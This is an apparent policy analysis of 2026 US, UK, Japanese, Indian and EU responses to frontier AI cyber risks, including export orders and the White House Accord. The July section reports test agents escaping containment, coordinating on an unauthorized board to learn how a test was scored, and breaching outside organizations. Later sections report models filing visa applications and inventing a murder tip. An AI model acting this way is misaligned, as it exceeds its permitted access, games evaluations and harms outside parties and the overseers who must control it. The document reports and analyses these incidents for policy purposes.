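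The security case for holding back Sol was reasonable. On ExploitBench, the test of building exploits from known browser flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's own tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but never completed a full attack unaided. The case for holding back Terra was much weaker. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, so withholding it protected very little. OpenAI didn't explain whether the government had asked for all three models to wait or the company had released them together on its own.

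### Does "deregulatory" still fit?

One reading of the events of June is that official discretion had replaced general rules. The official who told Axios that other models were safe enough added that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, wording that a licensing agency would use. Roytburg and Nolan quote two critics who also saw a form of licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor licensing regime".

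The other reading is that officials were improvising. The government's new framework wasn't due until August, and both companies had models ready in June. An official told Axios that Trump didn't want to hurt the industry. The order on Anthropic also undercut one of the president's programs, which promised selected companies faster export licenses to sell American AI to allies (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Officials planning a licensing system would probably have avoided that conflict and chosen a stronger legal basis. The administration had given up the most obvious one in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the export list.

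Improvisation better explains what happened in June, but companies had to plan around what officials had done, whatever the intent. A developer that has seen a competitor lose a model in an afternoon will ask permission even if no rule requires it.

The rulebook can still be called "deregulatory", since Congress had passed no licensing law and the Commerce Department had issued no general rule on AI models. But the term understates how much the government intervened. Biden's order had required developers to file reports but not to obtain a license. In June 2026, developers owed the government no reports, but it could force a company to take a model off the market the same day by sending a letter that gave no reasons. Free-market critics noticed this, including the R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's speech in Paris. Its *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government now had a kill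 switch to use every time a vulnerability turned up.

As far as anyone has reported, the government used even this discretion only against hacking. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). An official can send a letter without first getting others to agree on a list of dangers, so the compromises that may have narrowed the June order didn't apply here. But nobody had reported a comparable failure in Fable's biology safeguards, so the government had no similar occasion to act on another danger.

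### Favoritism and due process

Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over its supply-chain label, so many people suspected that the export order was another punishment. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, encouraged the suspicion when he celebrated the order and wrote that it proved him right to throw Anthropic out. Ball couldn't tell whether the government was waging "lawfare" against one company or was simply extreme about national security, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

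The evidence that the government used hacking as a pretext for punishing Anthropic is mixed. The government gave Anthropic a legal order with penalties but only made a request to OpenAI. However, OpenAI agreed and had not yet released its model, whereas Anthropic refused and had already released Fable. The request to OpenAI is also evidence that the government wasn't acting only out of hostility to Anthropic, since it restricted OpenAI as soon as OpenAI had a model close to Mythos. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to settle within three weeks. Hostility may still have made them quicker to issue a compulsory order and less willing to believe Anthropic's explanation.

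Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked what would persuade him to lift the order and who would decide. Without that information, a company can't challenge a decision effectively, and its competitors can't work out how to avoid the same treatment.

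There is a serious case for acting quickly and with some secrecy. A government that believes millions of people have just gained a hacking tool can't spend months collecting public comments, and publishing a working jailbreak would spread it. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that uncontrolled access to such technology is clearly dangerous and that technical fixes never last. He is just as worried about overly strict controls, which cost American companies the sales that fund their next products and push foreign buyers toward other suppliers.

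Lutnick could have acted quickly and still given Anthropic the evidence in confidence, set a date on which the order would lapse unless he renewed it, and let someone outside his department review it. Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards for any such power.

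The lack of standards could make hacking harder to prevent. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Fortune that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. A company that finds a hole in its own safeguards now has a reason to keep quiet, and a competitor that finds one has a reason to tell the government before the developer. The scale that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting might reduce both incentives. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same thing. The government could agree in advance to order a model offline only above a certain score, so that a developer could report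 a minor flaw without risking its whole product.

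## AI agents that broke into systems on their own, and the White House Accord

Trump's June order, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6 were all meant to keep a powerful model away from people who would misuse it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into real organizations that nobody had meant them to attack. These intrusions were hacking, which the administration had accepted as a real risk, but they also involved AI systems acting outside their developers' control, a danger that officials had mocked or left out of their documents for a year and a half. If officials accepted the risk of hacking to avoid claims about catastrophe, we would expect them to have treated the July intrusions purely as security lapses.

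### The July intrusions

Between July 11 and 13, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability and were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. Nearly 700 of them joined the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

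Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that two released models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and one internal model had breached three organizations during faulty tests dating back to April. In such tests, Anthropic asks a model to attack a practice system and intends to keep the model off the internet, according to a company statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

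### A leak, a crime or a loss of control

A security engineer would look first at the test environment. Both companies had told models to hack a practice target, and the barrier between that target and outside systems failed. On this view, OpenAI resembles a laboratory that let something escape. The government should ask it for better containment and a quick warning to anyone affected, and Hugging Face should close the holes that the agents used. These steps don't require deciding what the agents were trying to do, or whether they were trying to do anything. CISA already gives similar advice after ordinary intrusions.

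Computer-crime charges usually depend on a person's knowledge or intent. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, and a court can't convict a model. But the law can also hold people liable for harm that nobody intended. When a dog bites a stranger, for instance, some places make the owner pay only if the owner was careless, and others make the owner pay regardless. If the intrusion was a crime without a human culprit, the government has to make a similar choice about AI developers, and it needs investigators who can establish how careful the company was.

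The message board would worry a safety researcher more. A hole in a test environment explains how an agent could reach the internet, but not why hundreds of agents that were supposed to be working alone joined an attack on an outside company. Improving containment also helps less as models get better at escaping it. Someone who sees the event as a loss of control would want the government to examine how models behave when nobody is directing them, and perhaps to stop a company from training or releasing a model until the company can show that it would notice and stop misconduct.

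The July attack only partly fits the usual meaning of loss of control, in which developers cannot stop or correct the system. OpenAI didn't stop its agents during the attack because it apparently didn't know what they were doing. Once it knew, it moved to contain them, and nothing suggests that they resisted. The attack is fairly strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice a large group of its own agents attacking another company, but weak evidence about whether a future system could escape permanently.

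All three descriptions can be true of the same weekend, but they imply different burdens for a developer. Repairing a test environment is cheap, compensation may be expensive, and a company that halts training could lose its place in the market. The descriptions also show a limit of the June order, whose classified benchmark measures how well a model can hack but not whether it will hack without being asked.

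Incidents continued while officials were settling the rules. In the first week of August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies attended a White House meeting intended to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models. The newsletter *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covered the meeting alongside OpenAI's account of how the agents had coordinated and news of further hacks by AI agents. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 later listed Australian and American government websites among the targets of OpenAI's models, in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

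### The president as guardrail

In September, Amodei publicly described the danger as "loss of control" and called for developers to pace their work on new models. Altman and Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump instead said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Hindustan Times adds that he repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them.

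The remark about guardrails describes the events of June fairly well, even if it sounds like a boast. The government had taken Anthropic's models away from the public without publishing a rule or making a finding that anyone could contest. A president who thinks his own judgment is the safeguard can oppose regulation and still intervene whenever he likes.

About a week later, Trump said of the AI industry, "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). That sounds more like the prosecutor's view than the security engineer's. A week after that, he praised companies for agreeing to police themselves. He may not have had a single theory of the agent incidents, since it is hard to find one in these statements.

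### What the companies promised

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press used his own description in its headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The document is a single page, and it commits each company to four layers of control:

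1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, covering both their capabilities and their alignment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch.
2. An internal team to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the auditors and the internal team.

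The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after measuring different things. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it in court.

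The Accord covers more than hacking. It brings back biological and chemical threats, which the June order left out of its threshold, and adds alignment, which the administration had never listed as a danger. Alignment is how well a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend. The June order did not use the word "safety", but the Accord refers to improving "the safety of their systems" and to "a safe future for everyone", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

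One clause of the Accord seems to respond directly to the events of July. Under it, each company must keep its models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways". This covers an agent that attacks the wrong company, without mentioning escape, deception or takeover. The Accord does not prohibit intended hacking, such as when an NSA operator tells a model to break into a foreign network. The signatories could accept the clause whether they saw the Hugging Face attack as a poorly contained test or as an early warning of something much worse.

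The Accord does not mention AI systems that help build their successors, a danger Amodei had raised in June. In October, Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes the proposal as a way to give Washington a closer look.

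Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that, after the June order, the White House "apparently went in the other direction" in September. That is true of who examines the models, but the June order stayed in force. Officials now had a voluntary way to examine models for one danger but relied on the companies' word for several others. On the day of the signing, Vance welcomed this as a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

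### A channel to Beijing

Four days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

This fits awkwardly with citing China as the reason to worry about hacking, since governments don't usually agree to share information with a country they suspect of hacking them. But suppose agents in an American test break into a Chinese power company. Its engineers would see a very capable attacker coming from American servers and have good reason to think it was the NSA. A quick call from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake, and Beijing would need to be able to make the same call. Such a channel would have little use if the only intruders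 were spies and criminals, because governments don't call each other to admit espionage. It makes much more sense if officials think that AI systems may do things their own side did not intend.

The channel commits neither country to restrain its developers. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. His statement is consistent with the channel, because two rivals can warn each other about accidents without agreeing to slow down.

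### Clayton's task force

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had defended the label on Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Sacks is among the outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

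Trump told the group to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. Clayton's first public argument was also about staying ahead. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), an admiring account on a conservative site, quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the risks from adversaries. The Force, however, spent its first week on an American company's misbehaving model.

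On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. Another Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent in an invented one on July 18, which a spam filter caught. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7.

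None of these incidents was hacking. The model did not breach the State Department's systems, and the department did not process the applications. Anthropic classed these cases as less severe than the summer's intrusions and thought the Philadelphia model had only been producing example content for its task. The incidents still prompted what Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the task force's first "action".

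On October 9, the Force's leaders issued a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. They wrote that the process "is not optional" and called it a critical national security responsibility. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, saw this as a more active stance by the administration. But the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as even the Trump-friendly outlet PJ Media pointed out.

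The statement is evidence against the idea that officials accepted only hacking as a risk because it kept them out of the safety debate. They made their first demand on the whole industry in response to a model's unintended behavior, even though the model had only filled in a few stray web forms. Pride may have been part of the reason, since the forms had reached a government website. Officials still avoided discussing catastrophe, as they had before, and treated the model's conduct as an incident that its maker must report and clean up, much as a factory would report a spill.

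The Force went further at its first formal meeting, on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The 2025 Action Plan had treated control of AI models as a research subject, justified by military needs. The White House now listed it as a risk alongside hacking and biological weapons. Adding "accountability" made it a matter of corporate responsibility, which is easier for this administration to discuss than AI systems escaping human control.

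Michael will build the system companies will use to warn the government, and Clayton will run a working group on the Accord with Cairncross, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force also plans a committee that includes the Justice Department and the FTC to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The White House account of the meeting, as reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

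### Existing law

Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton's group has mostly looked for ways to hold companies responsible under existing laws. In a television interview on October 12, Kupor gave the clearest explanation of how that might work. He mentioned product liability and corporate responsibility, and suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He promised that officials would not simply take the companies' word for it, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

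Kupor also told executives who warn about losing control that companies should take their legal responsibilities seriously if they believe they are releasing products that they cannot control and that could cause harm. This lets him treat a company's claim about catastrophe as an admission, without having to agree or disagree with it. A lawyer for someone harmed by an AI agent would want to read the developer's old blog posts about the danger. Unfortunately, a cautious company may therefore be safer in court if it warns the public less.

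He rejected a general slowdown, making the familiar argument about China that rivals would carry on and that there is "no magical kill switch" for the technology. In June, however, the government had found something close to a kill switch for two American models.

The Justice Department then set up its own task force under an October 13 memorandum, which it announced on November 5. The memorandum addresses "misuse" by foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the task force would help ensure that the technology is "not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

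Nobody manipulated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas Blanche was describing crimes with a human culprit, which section 4 of the June order had already directed prosecutors to pursue. The memorandum could still lead to a prosecution of the developer, because the task force will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on judging companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors could use that guidance to decide how much care they expect from a company that tests hacking agents, though they would still need an offense to charge.

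### A wider subject with few new duties

By early December, the administration was paying attention to far more than hacking, but it had added few enforceable requirements for companies.

| Measure in 2026 | Dangers covered | What a company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| June order on frontier models | Hacking ability | Nothing, since companies volunteer their models for review |
| Accord, September 29 | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, alignment | Keep promises that no law enforces |
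| Reporting demand, October 9 | Any incident involving a company's model | Report and repair at once, though officials named no penalty |
| Justice Department task force, announced November 5 | Fraud and other crimes involving AI | Obey laws that already existed |

The argument that concern about hacking made wider oversight possible relies largely on the form these measures took. Security specialists have reported breaches, audited networks and published fixes for decades. Once the government had begun to apply those practices to AI companies, it was easy to ask for reports about other failures, such as a model inventing a tip about a murder. The Accord that Trump signed also accepts that it may one day "make sense to codify these steps" in law, a position few people would have expected him to endorse a year earlier.

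Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, expects the companies to form a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that sets standards for its own members. When Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, he oversaw one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. Nguyen thinks the task force will then consider whether the government needs legal powers over the AI body. He doesn't want the six companies to define safety by themselves, because nobody would trust the result. He would bring in a national laboratory to help decide what to measure, and add members such as hospitals, financial firms and public-interest groups.

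FINRA is a hard model to copy, though. It has thousands of members, and the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, whereas an AI developer could leave its industry group if it disliked the standards.

The opposing view is that the administration took up the wider worries without creating new duties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity, Hindustan Times reported. The timing gives some support to the suspicion about publicity. Trump announced the Accord and the Force five weeks before the midterm elections, when alarm about jobs and losing control of AI had largely overshadowed talk of its benefits, according to NDTV.

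Comparing the government's responses in June and July supports the skeptics more than the timing of events does. In June, Amazon's report about Fable described a jailbreak with no known victim, and within a day the Commerce Department had forced two models offline. In July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI received no comparable order. If demonstrations alone drove policy, the attack should have produced at least as firm a response as the jailbreak. Officials may have thought that OpenAI was already dealing with the problem, whereas they believed Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. Or they may have found it easier to imagine a criminal using Fable than to make sense of the July attack.

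On December 3, the six signatories met with officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. An auditor hired by the deadline could therefore spend a month with no agreed minimum standards to audit against. The deadlines are still useful because it is much easier to notice when a company misses one than when it breaks a promise to be careful.

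The network security practice of reporting incidents and then repairing the damage also suits some dangers better than others. After a company reports a break-in, the victim can change its passwords and patch its software. Reports of small failures may also help prevent a large one. But if a model gave someone workable help with a pathogen, or could not be stopped, even a prompt report would come too late to repair much of the damage. A government would have to act before such incidents, and none of these measures gave it the power to do so.

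The Force's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to media accounts relayed by Hindustan Times. The group's report is due around the middle of February 2027. If it recommends such a requirement, the administration will be seeking compulsory reports from companies on dangerous models, two years after Trump revoked the Biden order that required them.

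## The United Kingdom, Japan, India and the European Union compared

The Trump administration's record alone can't show whether opposition to AI regulation made it more receptive to warnings about hacking. Other governments with different politics heard the same warnings. The fairest comparison is with those that have declined or dropped a broad, binding AI safety law and have also taken a specific step against AI-enabled hacking. Japan and India meet both conditions. The United Kingdom barely does, since its ministers promised an AI law that has never appeared. The European Union has such a law, so it serves as a contrast. If the EU also worried about hacking, dislike of regulation can't fully explain the worry.

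### Britain drops the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, but "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. Vance used his summit speech to attack excessive regulation. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to work out what the government disagreed with. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, later noted in a letter to another peer that Britain had signed the summit's separate agreement on cybersecurity.

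On February 14, three days after Vance's speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people might use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Its partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's technical authority on cybersecurity.

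Lutnick made much the same changes in Washington nearly four months later, but he omitted a danger that Kyle had included. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) cited a scientific report warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He thought the country could not safely ignore these risks. He didn't name China, and he wanted AISI to test models wherever they came from.

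The UK government gradually backed away from its promised AI law. In July 2025, Twycross wrote that it was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation". In January 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said only that the government doesn't speculate about future legislation, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the law under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, the government also declined to support a bill to ban superintelligent AI, although it was considering narrower measures on national security.

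Britain therefore seems to have gone without a law more because of delay than conviction. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan was still willing in August 2026 to consider compulsory testing before release if it would help protect the public. Two months earlier, Trump had signed an order with a clause disclaiming any compulsory license.

### How a British cyber bill came to include loss of control

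Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told British business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found the model substantially better at cyber offense than any it had assessed before. She warned that criminals no longer needed rare expertise and would attack ordinary companies of every size. The measures she recommended were voluntary. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* lists regular discussion of cyber risk by company boards, rehearsals for an attack, and possibly insurance. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, spoke of "hostile states" as well as criminals, and asked AI companies to help build national defenses, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*.

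The government went further in October, after AI agents had broken into several organizations during tests. It had already used frontier AI in its own hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, and a monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan announced more of this work and promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers".

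A week later, on October 19, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that information could go abroad only to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would include the United States but exclude Japan and India.

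Commentators disagreed about how much the new clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies worldwide and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by a technology vendor, described a much weaker power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent had caused an incident. On his account, companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Officials could therefore find out how an agent had escaped from a test and shut down a British water company's pumps, but they might never hear about an agent that had tried and failed.

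Ministers may not have settled what the clause covers. Miller reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Much will depend on secondary legislation that the government has not yet drafted.

The clause still matters here because it would put loss of control into British law through a bill about network security. This is some evidence that concern about hacking can lead to laws on wider AI risks. The evidence is limited because Kyle had accepted in early 2025 that models themselves might be dangerous, and the cyber bill may simply have been the most convenient one available.

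Britain also accepted risks beyond hacking. On October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

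### Japanese banks prepare to switch off

Japan's parliament passed two laws in May 2025. The AI promotion law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no penalties under the law if they don't. The other law, on "active cyber defense", requires operators of critical infrastructure to report intrusions and lets the authorities disable servers used in attacks. Japan was therefore already willing to use binding measures against hacking a year before Mythos, though it placed almost none on AI developers.

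The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks, led Japan's most visible response to Mythos. On April 24, 2026, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met the heads of the central bank, the stock exchange group and the three largest banks, and they agreed to form a working group. Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* quotes her as warning that cyberattacks on finance "could immediately trigger credit uneasiness". Banks are closely connected and move money quickly, so trouble at one can spread to others before anyone fixes it. Katayama called the threat a crisis already at hand, although nobody had reported a break-in involving the model, according to Mediafax's *Japonia lansează un grup de lucru în domeniul financiar*.

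The group had 36 members, including the Bank of Japan and the Japanese branches of Anthropic and OpenAI. CNA's *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* reports that the security chief of Mizuho, one of the big banks, chaired it and that the American government would contribute. Katayama met Bessent in Tokyo on the day she announced these details.

Within a week of its first meeting, the group was considering a scenario in which a bank might deliberately shut down its systems because a model had found far more flaws in them than the bank could repair, according to a draft described in Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the head of the banking lobby warned in June that ATMs and online banking might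 have to stop.

A shutdown would stop an attacker from using flaws that nobody has had time to fix, but it would also cut customers off from their money. That could frighten them and cause the loss of confidence that Katayama feared. Telling the public in advance may reduce that danger, because people are less alarmed by an outage they expect.

None of these accounts names China or any other country as the likely attacker, and none describes a new duty for banks or AI developers. The official response also covered only hacking. That may be weak evidence of Japanese views on other AI dangers, since a financial regulator would not normally deal with pathogens or AI models that escape human control.

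### Indian banks get a deadline

India's information technology ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and conclude that the country doesn't need a separate AI law yet. But they list a broad range of risks, including biased systems, AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control.

Mythos narrowed the government's attention to cybersecurity. In April 2026, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in the banks and told them to secure their systems and report suspicious activity immediately, according to Singh's *Why Indian govt is warning banks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. On April 26, the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued an advisory about attacks that frontier models could make fast, cheap and automatic. It recommended installing critical patches within 24 hours,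 according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Indian Firms And Individuals Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). American federal agencies have longer, three days, to fix their most dangerous flaws, but their deadline is compulsory. Many small Indian businesses would struggle to install patches within 24 hours, but the advisory also recommends cheaper measures for them, covering updates, logins and training.

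The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, was more demanding. It told banks and other regulated firms to assess their defenses against the new threat, get their boards to approve the assessment, and produce a plan with a timetable by the end of June. *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The firms also had to test their systems with AI. Some wanted to use Mythos but were still waiting for Anthropic's approval, so a consultant at EY India suggested starting with any capable model available. One executive said companies were also wondering whether a foreign model might expose their internal systems or conflict with rules on keeping data in India.

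The Reserve Bank of India's deadline for banks is the clearest binding step that any of the three governments took in direct response to Mythos. It applies to possible victims of hacking, and no Indian authority told an AI developer to do anything. The explanation based on agency fit predicts this quite well, because the Reserve Bank already supervised the banks and could set them a deadline without a new AI law.

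Later warnings described a real criminal campaign. In October CERT-In warned of AI-assisted attacks on lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, and it updated the warning in early November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* reported that the attackers exploited weak systems and the connections through which programs order payments to make unauthorized transfers worth tens of millions of rupees. Despite India's border dispute with China, Indian officials in these accounts talked about criminals rather than presenting AI-enabled hacking as a Chinese threat.

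### Four dangers on the European list

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: loss of control, cyber offense, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs the code agrees to decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and to check its models against those limits. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

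European officials were therefore treating hacking as a frontier AI risk before Mythos existed, and they were not hostile to regulation. Biden's 2023 order took much the same approach. Governments that regulate AI share this concern with those that don't. Trump's June order is unusual in making hacking the only danger that counts toward its threshold.

### Waiting for American models

The EU has an AI law but did not get quick access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Britain's AISI was the only body outside the United States on Anthropic's early access list, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. The offer needed Washington's approval. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat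 de inteligenţă artificială* reports, citing sources close to the talks, that American officials had at first opposed giving the model to any foreign government because they wanted to keep the US lead in AI.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that access took five months of negotiation and that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra. Lutnick's June 12 letter required a license for any foreign use of Mythos 5, but it was in force for less than three weeks, so it can explain only a small part of the wait.

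Britain then lost some of its advantage. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to American organizations only. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had it, though his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American testers had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

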